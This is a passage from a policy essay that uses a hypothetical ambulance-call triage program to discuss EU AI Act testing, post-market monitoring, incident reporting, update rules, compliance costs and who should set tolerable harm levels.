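Before anyone acts on the program's rankings, the company can run it on live calls, with the output hidden from dispatchers, to look for missed emergencies. Doctors then review the calls on which the program and the dispatchers disagreed. They also need hospital records to find emergencies that both missed. Running it this way for seven months in one service could provide much of the main test's evidence without changing anyone's treatment.

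In the next stage, the company could let the program raise a call's priority above the dispatcher's ranking but not lower it. If the program ranked an emergency too low, this would do no harm as long as dispatchers still judged every call as carefully as before. However, more ambulances would go to minor cases. If dispatchers began to miss more emergencies, the company would know that they were relying on the program too much.

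The program would start ranking calls on its own only after that, and in just one service at first. If the earlier tests missed something and the true p is 0.01, three months in one service would result in 12 or 13 wrong downgrades and probably one avoidable death. Launching in all twenty services would result in 250 wrong downgrades and 25 deaths over the same period.

The company should decide in advance when to stop or expand the release. For example, it could stop if the program wrongly downgraded four of the first 1,250 life-threatening calls, which is three months' worth. Under this rule, a program with a p of 0.001 would be stopped about 4% of the time, and one with a p of 0.01 almost always. But a program with a p of 0.002 would be stopped only about a quarter of the time, and even three months with no failures would support only an upper bound of 0.0024 on p. A staged release therefore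 limits the damage from a serious mistake but can't replace a test designed to show that p is at most 0.001.

### What providers must monitor and report

Article 72 requires providers to have a post-market monitoring system. In the definition Osborne Clarke reproduces, this means collecting and reviewing experience from an AI system's use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The provider must base this monitoring on a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation, so it must exist before release.

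The original Act told the Commission to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, so that providers can tailor monitoring to their own organisation. Both are due by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules start for Annex III systems.

A useful plan for the ambulance program would state the alarm level, how the company will find wrong downgrades, and who may switch the program off. The ambulance service holds most of the data, so the purchase contract should require it to share them. The contract should also cover the program's logs, because Article 26 requires deployers to keep them for at least six months, which is too short for an alarm based on a full year.

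Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country where they happened. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page sets these deadlines, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident:

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law protecting individuals | 2 days |
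| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report a death as soon as it suspects that the system caused it, and other incidents once it finds a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. Its first report can be incomplete. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but it must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The ambulance company therefore can't patch the program after a death without telling the authorities first. It could probably switch the program off at once and keep an exact copy for investigators.

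The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. If the AI Office supervises a system, the provider reports to that office instead. Under the AI Act, medical device manufacturers report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations, because device law already covers deaths and injuries.

Incident reports are of little use for measuring failure rates. If p is 0.001, one service would have an avoidable death every two years on average, and if p doubled, it would have one a year. Nobody could recognise that change from so few reports, even if doctors agreed on which deaths the delay had caused. The reports are more useful for identifying a particular kind of failure. If two companies each report a death after their programs misread the same description of a stroke, the authority can warn everyone else.

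The European Commission was supposed to publish guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. It released a draft and a reporting template that September and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026, but the draft still appears to be the latest version.

According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft guidance counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime as possible incidents or malfunctions. They must be reported only if they directly or indirectly lead to one of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. A rise in p from 0.001 to 0.002 might therefore go unreported until someone connects it to an injury or death. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised the definition because many of its terms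 are vague or undefined.

The starting date is also confusing. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main high-risk requirements but kept the original date of 2 August 2026 for Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists both articles as applying since that date to products under Section A of Annex I. But the rules that classify those products as high-risk don't apply until August 2028, so it is hard to see how an authority could enforce the two articles against the products' makers before that.

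### What an update does to earlier evidence

After an update, the company has to check separately whether the law requires a new conformity assessment and whether the old test results still hold for the updated program, because the answers can differ.

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unforeseen change that affects its compliance or intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes "foreseen or planned" in the initial assessment, so planned updates to other systems are probably exempt too.

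Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through examples for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. In one, a retailer buys software that ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to judge its own employees for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds video analysis. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if nobody assessed them in advance. Schnurr finds it less clear whether the same is true of three other changes that could affect who gets an interview: the retailer only retrains the software on the past year's applications, it only lowers the cut-off for its shortlist, or the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

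What can be left until after release depends heavily on what the first assessment covered, and Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. A provider whose plan said "we will retrain the model regularly" could try to claim that almost any later version was planned. To be useful, a plan has to limit what may change and specify the test each new version must pass.

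The FDA's system for medical AI is stricter on this point. Under a US law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to market a device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan normally needs one. An expert outside the company has therefore read the plan, including the pass marks for its tests, before the first update. For the ambulance program and most other Annex III systems, the AI Act leaves that review to the provider.

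If the ambulance service itself substantially modifies the program, it becomes the provider and takes over the testing duties. Under the Digital Omnibus, the original company must then give the service sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

Even a planned update that needs no new assessment can make old test results unreliable. Which tests the company has to repeat depends on what changed:

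| Change to the ambulance program | New conformity assessment? | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New screen layout | Probably not | Comparison of old and new rankings; call-takers' reactions |
| Lower score needed for the top category | Unclear, unless planned | False alarms and other patients' waiting times |
| Retraining on newer calls of the same kind | Not if properly planned | Missed emergencies and false alarms on fresh calls, overall and by group |
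| New underlying language model | Probably, unless planned | All tests, including attacks and a silent run |
| Calls in a new language | Yes, if outside the assessed purpose | All tests for the new callers, and for existing callers if the model changed |

For the new screen, the company can run both versions on 100,000 archived life-threatening calls, a year's worth from twenty services, without any review by doctors. If every ranking matches, the company can be 95% confident that the new version ranks at most 3 in 100,000 such calls differently, so the old results on ranking still hold almost in full. The company still has to test people's reactions again, because they might overlook a warning that has moved to a corner of the screen.

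Lowering the score needed for the top category can't make the program miss more life-threatening calls, because every call that reached the category before will still reach it. Retraining can change how any call is ranked, so the program has to be tested again on a fresh sample. One service receives only 1,250 life-threatening calls in three months, so a company with a single customer can't retrain and repeat the 2,995-call test every quarter. It has to update less often or find more calls.

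The company may also have to test systems it didn't change. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. After an update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients, the second receives scores unlike those its developers tested it on and may miss patients who are getting worse. If another program used the ambulance rankings to choose which vehicle to send, the two companies would need to test the programs together after each update.

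Urgent fixes can't wait for a full test. If an updated system starts to miss strokes, the safest response is usually to go back to the last version that passed, so the company should keep that version ready to run and practise switching back to it.

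## What testing costs and when more of it stops paying

Suppose each life-threatening call in the ambulance company's test costs €40 to prepare. That pays two doctors for about ten minutes each and leaves a little for finding the recording and settling disagreements. The 2,995-call test then costs about €120,000, and the company's managers may well ask whether 1,000 calls would do. That depends on what else they have to pay for and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

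### Where the money goes

Labelled calls are the main cost that rises directly with the length of the test. The €40 figure is based on the company tracing the calls from hospital records. Screening 300,000 random calls instead, even at €1 per call, would cost more than twice as much as the doctors.

The other costs depend little on the length of the test. Planning a test and analysing the results takes about as long for 1,000 calls as for 3,000, and the company needs a quality management system however long its tests are. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed estimate of that system's cost in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the European Commission. They estimate that a company with 100 employees would spend roughly €85,000 to €165,000 on setting up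 and documenting the system and training staff.

Delay is easy to overlook because no one is billed for it. A program that just met the company's limit would cut avoidable deaths from the dispatchers' ten a year to 0.5, so each month of delay means about 0.8 more deaths.

| Cost | Amount for the ambulance company | Does it rise with the number of test calls? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled calls | €119,800 for 2,995 calls | Yes, in proportion |
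| Planning and analysis | A few weeks of staff time | Barely |
| Quality management system | About €85,000 to €165,000 to set up | No |
| Outside assessment | None required | Only if the assessor runs the tests |
| Delay | About 0.8 avoidable deaths a month | Yes, unless more people share the work |

The doctors' reviews add up to about 1,000 hours. Ten doctors could finish in under three weeks, while one would need half a year. If the recordings already exist, hiring more doctors is a better way to save time than shortening the test.

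### How much of the official estimate is for testing

Renda and colleagues estimated the yearly cost of meeting five requirements that the Commission was then considering. They assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop and that staff cost €32 an hour.

| Requirement | Estimated cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
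| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. Renda and colleagues expected the total to fall to €18,629, or 11%, by 2025, after subtracting the cost of work that companies would do anyway.

Testing falls mostly under the accuracy and robustness line, which includes €5,000 for security specialists, €3,200 for a twentieth of a data scientist's year, and 79 hours of other staff time. Only about 20 of those hours are for accuracy, including finding outside test data and calculating the results. At €32 an hour, those 20 hours cost €643, enough to label 16 emergency calls. The training data line contains another 28 hours of testing, costing €899. Even if all of this counts as testing, it comes to €11,632, or 40% of the total.

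The estimate therefore mostly covers the organisation and paperwork around a test. It could hardly cover more, because nobody had set a required level from which to calculate a sample size. Renda and colleagues also looked at other regulated products, where testing cost between €100 and €1 million, and settled on €10,000 for an average company. Experts at their workshop thought that figure might be too low because there were no common procedures for testing AI. Most also thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists.

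Outside assessment would add about €23,000 per system. The company would spend €4,800 of this on preparing documents and pay a notified body the other €18,200, including €7,600 for 19 hours of testing. The ambulance company avoids this cost because it may assess its own program. The estimates exclude legal advice, at €250 to €1,600 an hour, and the cost of delay.

The Commission's own estimate was much lower. In the memorandum accompanying its 2021 proposal, it expected a provider to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on an average high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Renda and colleagues give the same €3,000 to €7,500 range for a notified body's review of one product's documents, which takes one to two and a half days. A verification budget based on this range would cover a review of the provider's test report but no new testing.

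### The €31 billion estimate

A far larger figure soon attracted more attention. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Mueller (2021) estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused its study, probably by multiplying the 17% by all European spending on AI. The arithmetic supports CEPS, because the study's higher forecast of AI investment for 2021 to 2025 totals €182 billion, and 17% of that is €31 billion. But the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total, and companies already do some of the required work. With both corrections, the study's tables give €1.0 billion to €2.4 billion for the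 same five years, or up to €4.4 billion including outside assessment.

The dispute over small firms is less one-sided. Mueller warned in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the press release for the report, that a typical small or medium-sized firm deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS replied that this figure probably came from adding two of its own, €330,000 for setting up a quality management system and €71,400 for a year's upkeep. But Renda and colleagues do the same addition. For a firm with 100 employees and no such system, they give a first-year cost of €264,400 to €401,450, including the assessment of one product.

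Whether to count that cost depends on how many firms already have a quality management system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that, according to Commission staff, most companies making AI systems already have one, and including the cost would be "misleading". That is plausible for makers of medical devices but less so for a start-up that filters job applications. Mueller mistakenly called €400,000 the cost for a typical firm that deploys an AI system, when it is the top of the range for a firm that develops one and has no quality management system yet.

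Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, criticised both the Commission's analysis and that of the Center for Data Innovation, which they called a "high-profile US lobbyist". But the €31 billion figure was still in use in March 2026, when it appeared in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece by Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE.

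### The numbers behind the Digital Omnibus

When the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in November 2025, it had little new evidence on costs. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reused the Commission's 2021 totals of €100 million to €500 million a year for compliance and about €100 million for verification. It estimated that a lack of harmonised standards would raise these costs by 34%, or €68 million to €204 million a year.

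The 34% comes from a survey with 44 responses from companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early. Of the respondents, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, 27% expected a rise of 20% to 50%, and 40% gave no figure. Taking the middle of each range, counting "more than 80%" as 80%, and treating companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase gives 34%. Leaving those companies out would give 57%, though neither figure is very reliable.

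None of the calculated savings comes from shorter tests. The largest, about €223 million a year, comes from dropping a duty to train staff in AI. The Commission acknowledged that it lacked reliable evidence to cost several other measures. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* called the package's estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided", because other effects could outweigh the savings.

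*Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that an organisation needs 6 to 12 months to put a single technical standard into practice. That is longer than the ambulance company needs to label its calls, even with one doctor doing all the work.

### Why small firms pay more

A firm with ten employees needs many of the same procedures as a firm with a hundred. Renda and colleagues assumed that half the cost of setting up and auditing a quality management system is fixed and that the other half grows with the number of staff. They treated yearly upkeep as entirely fixed. For a firm without an existing system, their formula gives these costs for the first year and the first product:

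| Employees | Total cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000 to €252,000 | €17,700 to €25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000 to €319,000 | €4,300 to €6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000 to €401,000 | €2,600 to €4,000 |

These figures are rough. They rest largely on estimates from one expert at the medical technology company Philips, which six of 11 workshop respondents considered the most realistic. They also include outside audits, which most Annex III providers don't need. But the pattern would probably hold with better data.

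Test data are an even clearer case, because the number of calls needed doesn't depend on the company's size. If the company sells its program to twenty ambulance services, the 2,995 calls cost about €6,000 per customer. A competitor with one customer has to recover the full €120,000 from that customer. Some firms told Renda and colleagues they might avoid regulated systems altogether.

The Digital Omnibus extended several existing privileges to firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These firms get simpler documentation, more proportionate quality management, priority access to sandboxes and lower caps on fines. The Commission valued the simpler documentation at about €2,000 per system, enough to pay for 50 labelled calls.

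Sharing the cost of testing would be better than letting small firms run shorter tests, since a caller having a heart attack is in the same danger whoever wrote the software. If five companies split the cost of one set of 2,995 labelled calls, each would spend about €24,000. A neutral body would have to hold the calls and run the tests. Participants in the workshops for the 2021 study suggested similar arrangements, and some pointed to Singapore, which subsidises testing for small firms.

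### What happened with medical devices

The EU had already tightened its rules for medical devices through the Medical Device Regulation, which was adopted in 2017 and took effect in May 2021. The regulation required more clinical evidence and moved most medical software into classes that need outside assessment. The notified bodies that carry out these assessments also had to qualify again, and only about twenty had done so when the rules took effect.

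Long queues for certificates followed. By October 2022, according to the Commission, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. Manufacturers reported in a survey published in July 2022 by MedTech Europe, the industry association, that a certificate took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as before. In March 2023 the EU, fearing shortages, gave most older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, to be certified under the new rules.

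The backlog and the extension are well documented, but their causes are harder to separate. Notified bodies complained that many applications arrived incomplete, so manufacturers caused some of the wait themselves.

The evidence on withdrawn products is weaker. More than half of the manufacturers in the MedTech Europe survey planned to drop some of their devices, but they were reporting plans to an association that was campaigning to change the rules, and manufacturers retire old products anyway. The EU had no complete register that could show how many devices disappeared because of the regulation. Children's heart specialists gave more specific warnings about catheters for newborns. Such products sell in small numbers, so a fixed certification cost can easily exceed the profit on them.

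Renda and colleagues collected price lists from notified bodies, which charged about €400 an hour for reviewing documents and €300 for on-site audits. Manufacturers say their total fees rose steeply. But old and new certificates involve different amounts of work, and hourly prices alone don't show how much the regulation added to costs.

Little of this money seems to have paid for software tests. Experts told Renda and colleagues that notified bodies seldom, if ever, tested individual products containing software, because they lacked the expertise and feared liability for defects they missed. They reviewed documents and quality systems instead. The experience is therefore a good warning about requiring outside assessment before there are enough assessors, but it is little help in estimating the cost of a larger test sample. Nor can anyone tell from these figures whether the regulation was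 worth its cost, because there is no comparable estimate of how many patients the stricter rules protected.

### When another test call stops paying

A longer zero-failure test lets fewer bad programs through but rejects more good ones. We can use a simple model with invented numbers to weigh both risks against the price of the calls.

The harm from a mistake depends on what the program replaces. The dispatchers in the example miss 2% of life-threatening calls, so even a mediocre program would save lives. Suppose the company instead sells to a second service of the same size, whose dispatchers miss only 0.07%. The company thinks there is an 80% chance that its program is good, with a p of 0.0001, and a 20% chance that it is bad, with a p of 0.005.

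Over a year, a bad program would cause about 2.15 more avoidable deaths than these dispatchers, and a good one would prevent 0.3. The company values each death at €3.5 million, close to the €3.3 million that a 2019 Commission handbook uses for transport accidents. At the company's figure, approving a bad program costs about €7.5 million, and refusing a good one costs about €1 million.

If the company runs a zero-failure test with n calls, its expected cost in euros is:

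40n + 1.5m × e^(−0.005n) + 0.8m × (1 − e^(−0.0001n))

Here m stands for million. The first term is the price of the calls. The second is the cost of approving a bad program (20% of €7.5 million), multiplied by the chance that such a program passes. The third is the cost of refusing a good program (80% of €1 million), multiplied by the chance that it fails. In thousands of euros, rounded:

| Calls | Price of calls | Approving a bad program | Refusing a good program | Total |
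|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 300 | 12 | 335 | 24 | 370 |
| 840 | 34 | 22 | 64 | 121 |
| 1,300 | 52 | 2 | 98 | 152 |
| 2,995 | 120 | 0 | 207 | 327 |

The total cost is lowest at about 840 calls. One more call would prevent about €112 of expected harm, but labeling it would cost €40 and the added risk of refusing a good program would cost about €74, so further calls would cost more than they save.

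If approving a bad program cost ten times as much, the best test would be only 460 calls longer, at about 1,300. Every 460 extra calls make a bad program ten times less likely to pass, because e^(−0.005 × 460) is about 0.1, so the best length grows with the logarithm of the harm. The dollar value placed on a life matters even less, because it affects the cost of both kinds of mistake. US transport officials use a value about four times as high, and multiplying both costs by four raises the best length only from 840 calls to about 900.

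### Why the model's answer is not 2,995

The 2,995-call test protects callers from any program with a p above 0.001, however unlikely the company thinks such a program is. In the model, a bad program has a p of 0.005, five times as high, which makes it much easier to catch. It has only a 1.5% chance of getting through 840 calls. A program with a p just above 0.001 would get through 43% of the time, but the model doesn't include such programs.

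The result depends heavily on this assumption. With a bad p of 0.005, a test of 2,995 calls would be the cheapest choice only if approving the program cost more than €300 billion, whereas about €10 million would be enough with a bad p of 0.001. So a company that wants to use the shorter test should have good evidence that its program is either excellent or clearly bad, which development tests rarely provide. After 840 clean calls, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is still about 0.0036, so the program would not have met the company's acceptance criterion.

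The assumed chance of a bad program matters too:

| Chance that the program is bad | Best number of calls |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 200 |
| 5% | About 530 |
| 20% | About 840 |
| 50% | About 1,080 |

In the model, testing is not worthwhile when the assumed chance is below about 0.4%. A confident company could convince itself that the chance is that low and skip testing, so someone without a stake in the product should at least review the chances the company assumes.

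The zero-failure rule is also expensive here, because much of the cost comes from refusing good programs. If the company allows one failure, the best test has about 1,390 calls. The company labels 550 more calls, but the total expected cost falls from €121,000 to €74,000. Allowing two failures would raise the cost to about €82,000.

The model also assumes that the recordings already exist. If the company had to wait for new calls, a service of this size would receive one life-threatening call every 105 minutes. In the model, a good program is worth €1 million a year and the program has an 80% chance of being good, so waiting for each call would cost about €160, four times the cost of labelling it. The best zero-failure test would then shrink to about 660 calls.

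In the model, the best choice for the first service, whose dispatchers miss 2%, is to release the program untested. Even the bad version would prevent 7.5 avoidable deaths a year there, so a zero-failure test could only do harm, by keeping the program out. But this holds only because the model leaves out programs that are worse than the dispatchers. The company can't rule out such a program without at least 149 clean calls. Insisting on 2,995 calls does real harm in such a service if the test delays the release. The case for requiring that many is stronger if the company can label archived calls within a few weeks.

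### The same calculation for drug trials

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used this kind of reasoning to ask how strict drug trials should be. By convention, a trial is designed so that a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The researchers replaced that fixed limit with one that minimises expected harm. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, while rejecting a useful one leaves them with the disease. The researchers estimated both harms from US data on the burden of disease and assumed even odds that a new drug works.

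The best limit was roughly 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was between 1% and 2%, stricter than the convention.

The same reasoning explains why the two ambulance services need different tests. How strict a test should be depends on how much better or worse the program might be than the care people get now. Deadlier emergencies don't always call for a stricter test, because callers can die of the dispatchers' mistakes as well as the program's. The first service is like the pancreatic cancer case because waiting is dangerous there, and the second is like the prostate cancer case.

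The comparison with drugs has limits. A patient with pancreatic cancer can often learn about a drug's risks and decide whether to take it, but someone calling an ambulance doesn't choose the software. A regulator can insist on further trials of a drug it approved on weak evidence. Doctors can also stop prescribing the drug to particular patients, while a control room uses the same program for everyone.

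### Objections to pricing harm

Many people object to putting a price on death. In 1973, Ford calculated that preventing fuel leaks when cars rolled over would cost $137 million and bring benefits worth only $49.5 million, valuing each death prevented at $200,000. The calculation became notorious as a case of a company trading lives for money, even though the value per death came from the US road safety regulator.

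Any fixed test length accepts some risk to save time or money, even if no one puts a price on harm. The model at least shows which assumptions lead to which test. The more practical problem, as Ford's example suggests, is that a company that pays for the test and keeps the profits has a strong incentive to set the cost of harm low and the cost of delay high. Using official values for a death helps a little, but the model's result depends much more on how likely a program is to be bad and how often a bad one fails, and the company supplies both estimates.

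The model also adds up gains and losses regardless of who they affect. The company can run the calculation separately for each group, as with its other tests, but it still has to decide whether a gain for one group can ever justify a loss for another.

The method stops working much sooner for fundamental rights. A recruitment company could estimate the wages a wrongly rejected applicant loses, but it can't justify discrimination by showing that a fairer tool would cost more. Once the law or a regulator has set the limit, a provider could still use the method to decide how many applications to test.

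## Who should set the required level

The ambulance company's managers decided that 0.5 avoidable deaths a year would be acceptable, and the people who might need an ambulance had no say. How much that matters depends on which decision is being made. How much harm to tolerate is a value judgement about who bears which risk. Choosing how to measure a program against that limit requires statisticians, engineers and doctors, and deciding whether a given program passes requires someone who reads the evidence carefully and gains nothing from the result.

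Different bodies can decide how much harm is tolerable, how to measure it, and whether a system passes. Whoever decides how much harm is tolerable should above all be accountable to the people at risk, since expertise in software doesn't qualify anyone to say how many missed heart attacks are too many. Whoever chooses the measurement method most needs knowledge, and whoever judges the system most needs independence. All three decisions have to be made in time to be useful.

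| Who decides | Tolerable harm | Measurement method | Verdict on a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Most accountable, but slow | Too little knowledge | Unsuitable |
| European Commission | Accountable at one remove, and faster | Has its own scientists | Too few staff |
| Standards committees | Little public accountability | Most knowledge | Don't assess products |
| Sector regulators | Know the harm and the existing service | Good in older fields, weak in new ones | Independent, but short of laboratories |
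| Providers | Gain from a lenient limit | Know the system best | Fastest and least independent |
| Notified bodies | No public mandate | Practical experience of many products | Full access, but providers pay them |
| Licensed private regulators | No public mandate | Could compete to find better methods | Fast, but providers choose them |

### Legislators and the Commission

Legislators have the best claim to decide how many deaths are tolerable, because voters can remove them. They have set numerical limits before, but a limit is worth little without a good method of measurement. In a 2007 regulation, the European Parliament and the Council limited the nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometre from the Euro 6 stage onwards. Many cars met that limit in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road, because the official test was a poor imitation of driving.

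Legislators are also slow. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and even postponing part of it took eight months. This delay matters less for setting a limit on tolerable harm than for choosing test methods, because a limit on avoidable deaths doesn't depend on whether a program uses hand-written rules or a language model. The number of high-risk uses is a bigger obstacle, since Annex III lists roughly two dozen and Parliament is unlikely to debate a limit on harm for each.

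The Commission can act faster, and it has already set pass marks for HIV tests, but national representatives have to approve common specifications before it adopts them. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade authority, warns that extending them to more laws before the EU reforms its standards system could cause fragmentation and uncertainty, and notes that the copyright questions remain unresolved. Manufacturers' associations such as Orgalim have long wanted common specifications to remain a last resort. KAN, a German occupational safety body that brings together employers, unions and public authorities, also criticised them in October 2024, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*.

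These objections are strongest where the European Commission would replace a committee's technical work, and weaker where it would only set a single figure for tolerable harm that a committee could build its methods around. But the Commission doesn't seem eager to set one. In February 2026 it said that it was not planning common specifications for the AI Act and might fill the gaps with guidance instead, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

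### Sector regulators

The authorities that oversee ambulance services already make decisions of this kind. England's health service expects ambulances to reach patients with life-threatening emergencies in seven minutes on average, and several German states have legal time limits for arrival. Authorities that set such targets accept that some patients will wait too long, because stricter targets would require more vehicles and crews. A health authority that can set a response time can also set a limit on missed emergencies, and it's better placed than a software company to find out how many emergencies the authority's dispatchers miss today.

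Regulators can grow too close to the companies they supervise, as in the Boeing case. They also have a reason to demand more testing than the public would want, because they get the blame if they approve a dangerous product, while few people notice when a delay leads to deaths. Publishing the required level and the reasoning behind it would help with both problems, since outsiders could compare that level with the record of the existing service.

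Another objection is that 27 countries might set 27 different limits. This would complicate sales, but it wouldn't require 27 times as much testing. If one country allowed a p of 0.001 and another 0.0005, a single test of 5,990 life-threatening calls with no failures would satisfy both. Disagreement over which calls count as life-threatening would be a bigger problem, because doctors would have to relabel the recordings.

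The case for letting sector regulators set the required level is much weaker in sectors that have no regulator. For example, no authority licenses recruitment tools the way EASA certifies aircraft. Equality bodies know discrimination law, but few have statisticians, and labour inspectors mostly deal with people who already have a job.

### Providers and notified bodies

Under the draft standard on risk management, the provider decides how much risk is acceptable. Providers know their systems best and can decide without waiting for anyone, and a provider that sets a reckless limit risks fines and lawsuits. But a lenient limit lets the provider spend less on testing and sell earlier, while the callers who bear the risk can't choose another program.

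A defender of provider choice could reply that the customer can set its own limit. A public ambulance service, for example, answers to a local or national government, and it could write a limit into the tender and refuse any program that doesn't meet it. This is a safeguard for large public buyers, but it fails when the buyer's interests differ from those of the people affected. An employer that buys a tool for filtering applications wants a short list of good candidates and may care little how many other good candidates the tool rejected.

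Notified bodies are better suited to judging systems than to setting the required level. They see competing products, so they can recognise an unusually lax limit, but they have no public mandate to decide what risk people should bear. They also have no role in most Annex III uses. If two notified bodies applied different minimums, providers would have a reason to hire the more lenient one. The AI Act provides for groups in which notified bodies coordinate their work, and these groups could agree on the evidence to ask for.

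### Who sits on the standards committee

The fiercest dispute concerns JTC 21, the committee writing the standards for the AI Act. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published *Bias baked in*, a report on the committee's membership. It found that 55% of the 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for US companies, including Microsoft and IBM.

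The European Commission, however, cites a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent to the committee's experts in March 2025. The Commission says the results indicate that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together make up more than half of the committee.

The two counts may differ partly because the Observatory grouped consultants with companies, while the consultants may have described themselves as independent. The Observatory wants self-employed consultants to disclose whom they represent, because they can have clients on either side of the argument. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because CEN-CENELEC keeps the survey results on a platform for members. Even there, the only affiliation recorded for each expert is the national standards body that appointed them.

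The number of members also doesn't show how much time each can spend. A large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for years. ETUC, the trade union confederation, receives an average EU operating grant of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not just on AI. The consumer group ANEC gets €1.37 million. The Commission concedes that such groups still struggle with how long the process takes and how much it costs to take part.

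Still, large technology companies don't control the committee alone. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents smaller firms, chairs the working group for the risk management standard. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, ANEC has experts in every working group, and the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, also participate actively. Under a 2022 EU law, only national standards bodies may take the main decisions on standards that the Commission has requested, so companies can't vote on those decisions and have to persuade the national bodies instead.

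Companies' views differ as well. On 3 December 2026, the *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) by SBS and two other business groups called for stronger representation of small firms. SMEunited, one of those two groups, warned in a press release on EUbusiness, *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that the Commission's proposed reform could reduce small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation.

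The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who build such systems, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. These are good reasons to have companies help decide how to label test cases or correct for multiple calls about the same accident, but not to let them decide how many emergencies a program may miss. The people who build and sell the program know no more than anyone else about how many misses are acceptable.

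### Value judgements in private hands

In 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making. These bodies had little experience with fundamental rights, and the groups that had it lacked the money and technical staff to follow the work. The European Parliament also could not veto a standard. Parliament and the member states can now formally object to a standard after the Commission has cited it, but the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

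Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024) took the argument further in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default*. A committee dealing with a concept like fairness can answer the hard questions itself, which raises doubts about its democratic legitimacy, or it can look for answers on which people already agree. Where there is no agreement, it will leave the matter open, and AI developers or users will decide. The draft risk management standard fits that prediction closely, because it has providers define acceptable risk for themselves.

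Defenders of standards bodies usually reply that these bodies have always made value judgements, with good results. For example, committees decided how reliable an emergency stop should be, and few people objected. Committees work by consensus, which in standardisation means that no important interest maintains its opposition on a substantial point. A large company therefore can't simply outvote a trade union expert, and manufacturers will probably follow a rule agreed this way.

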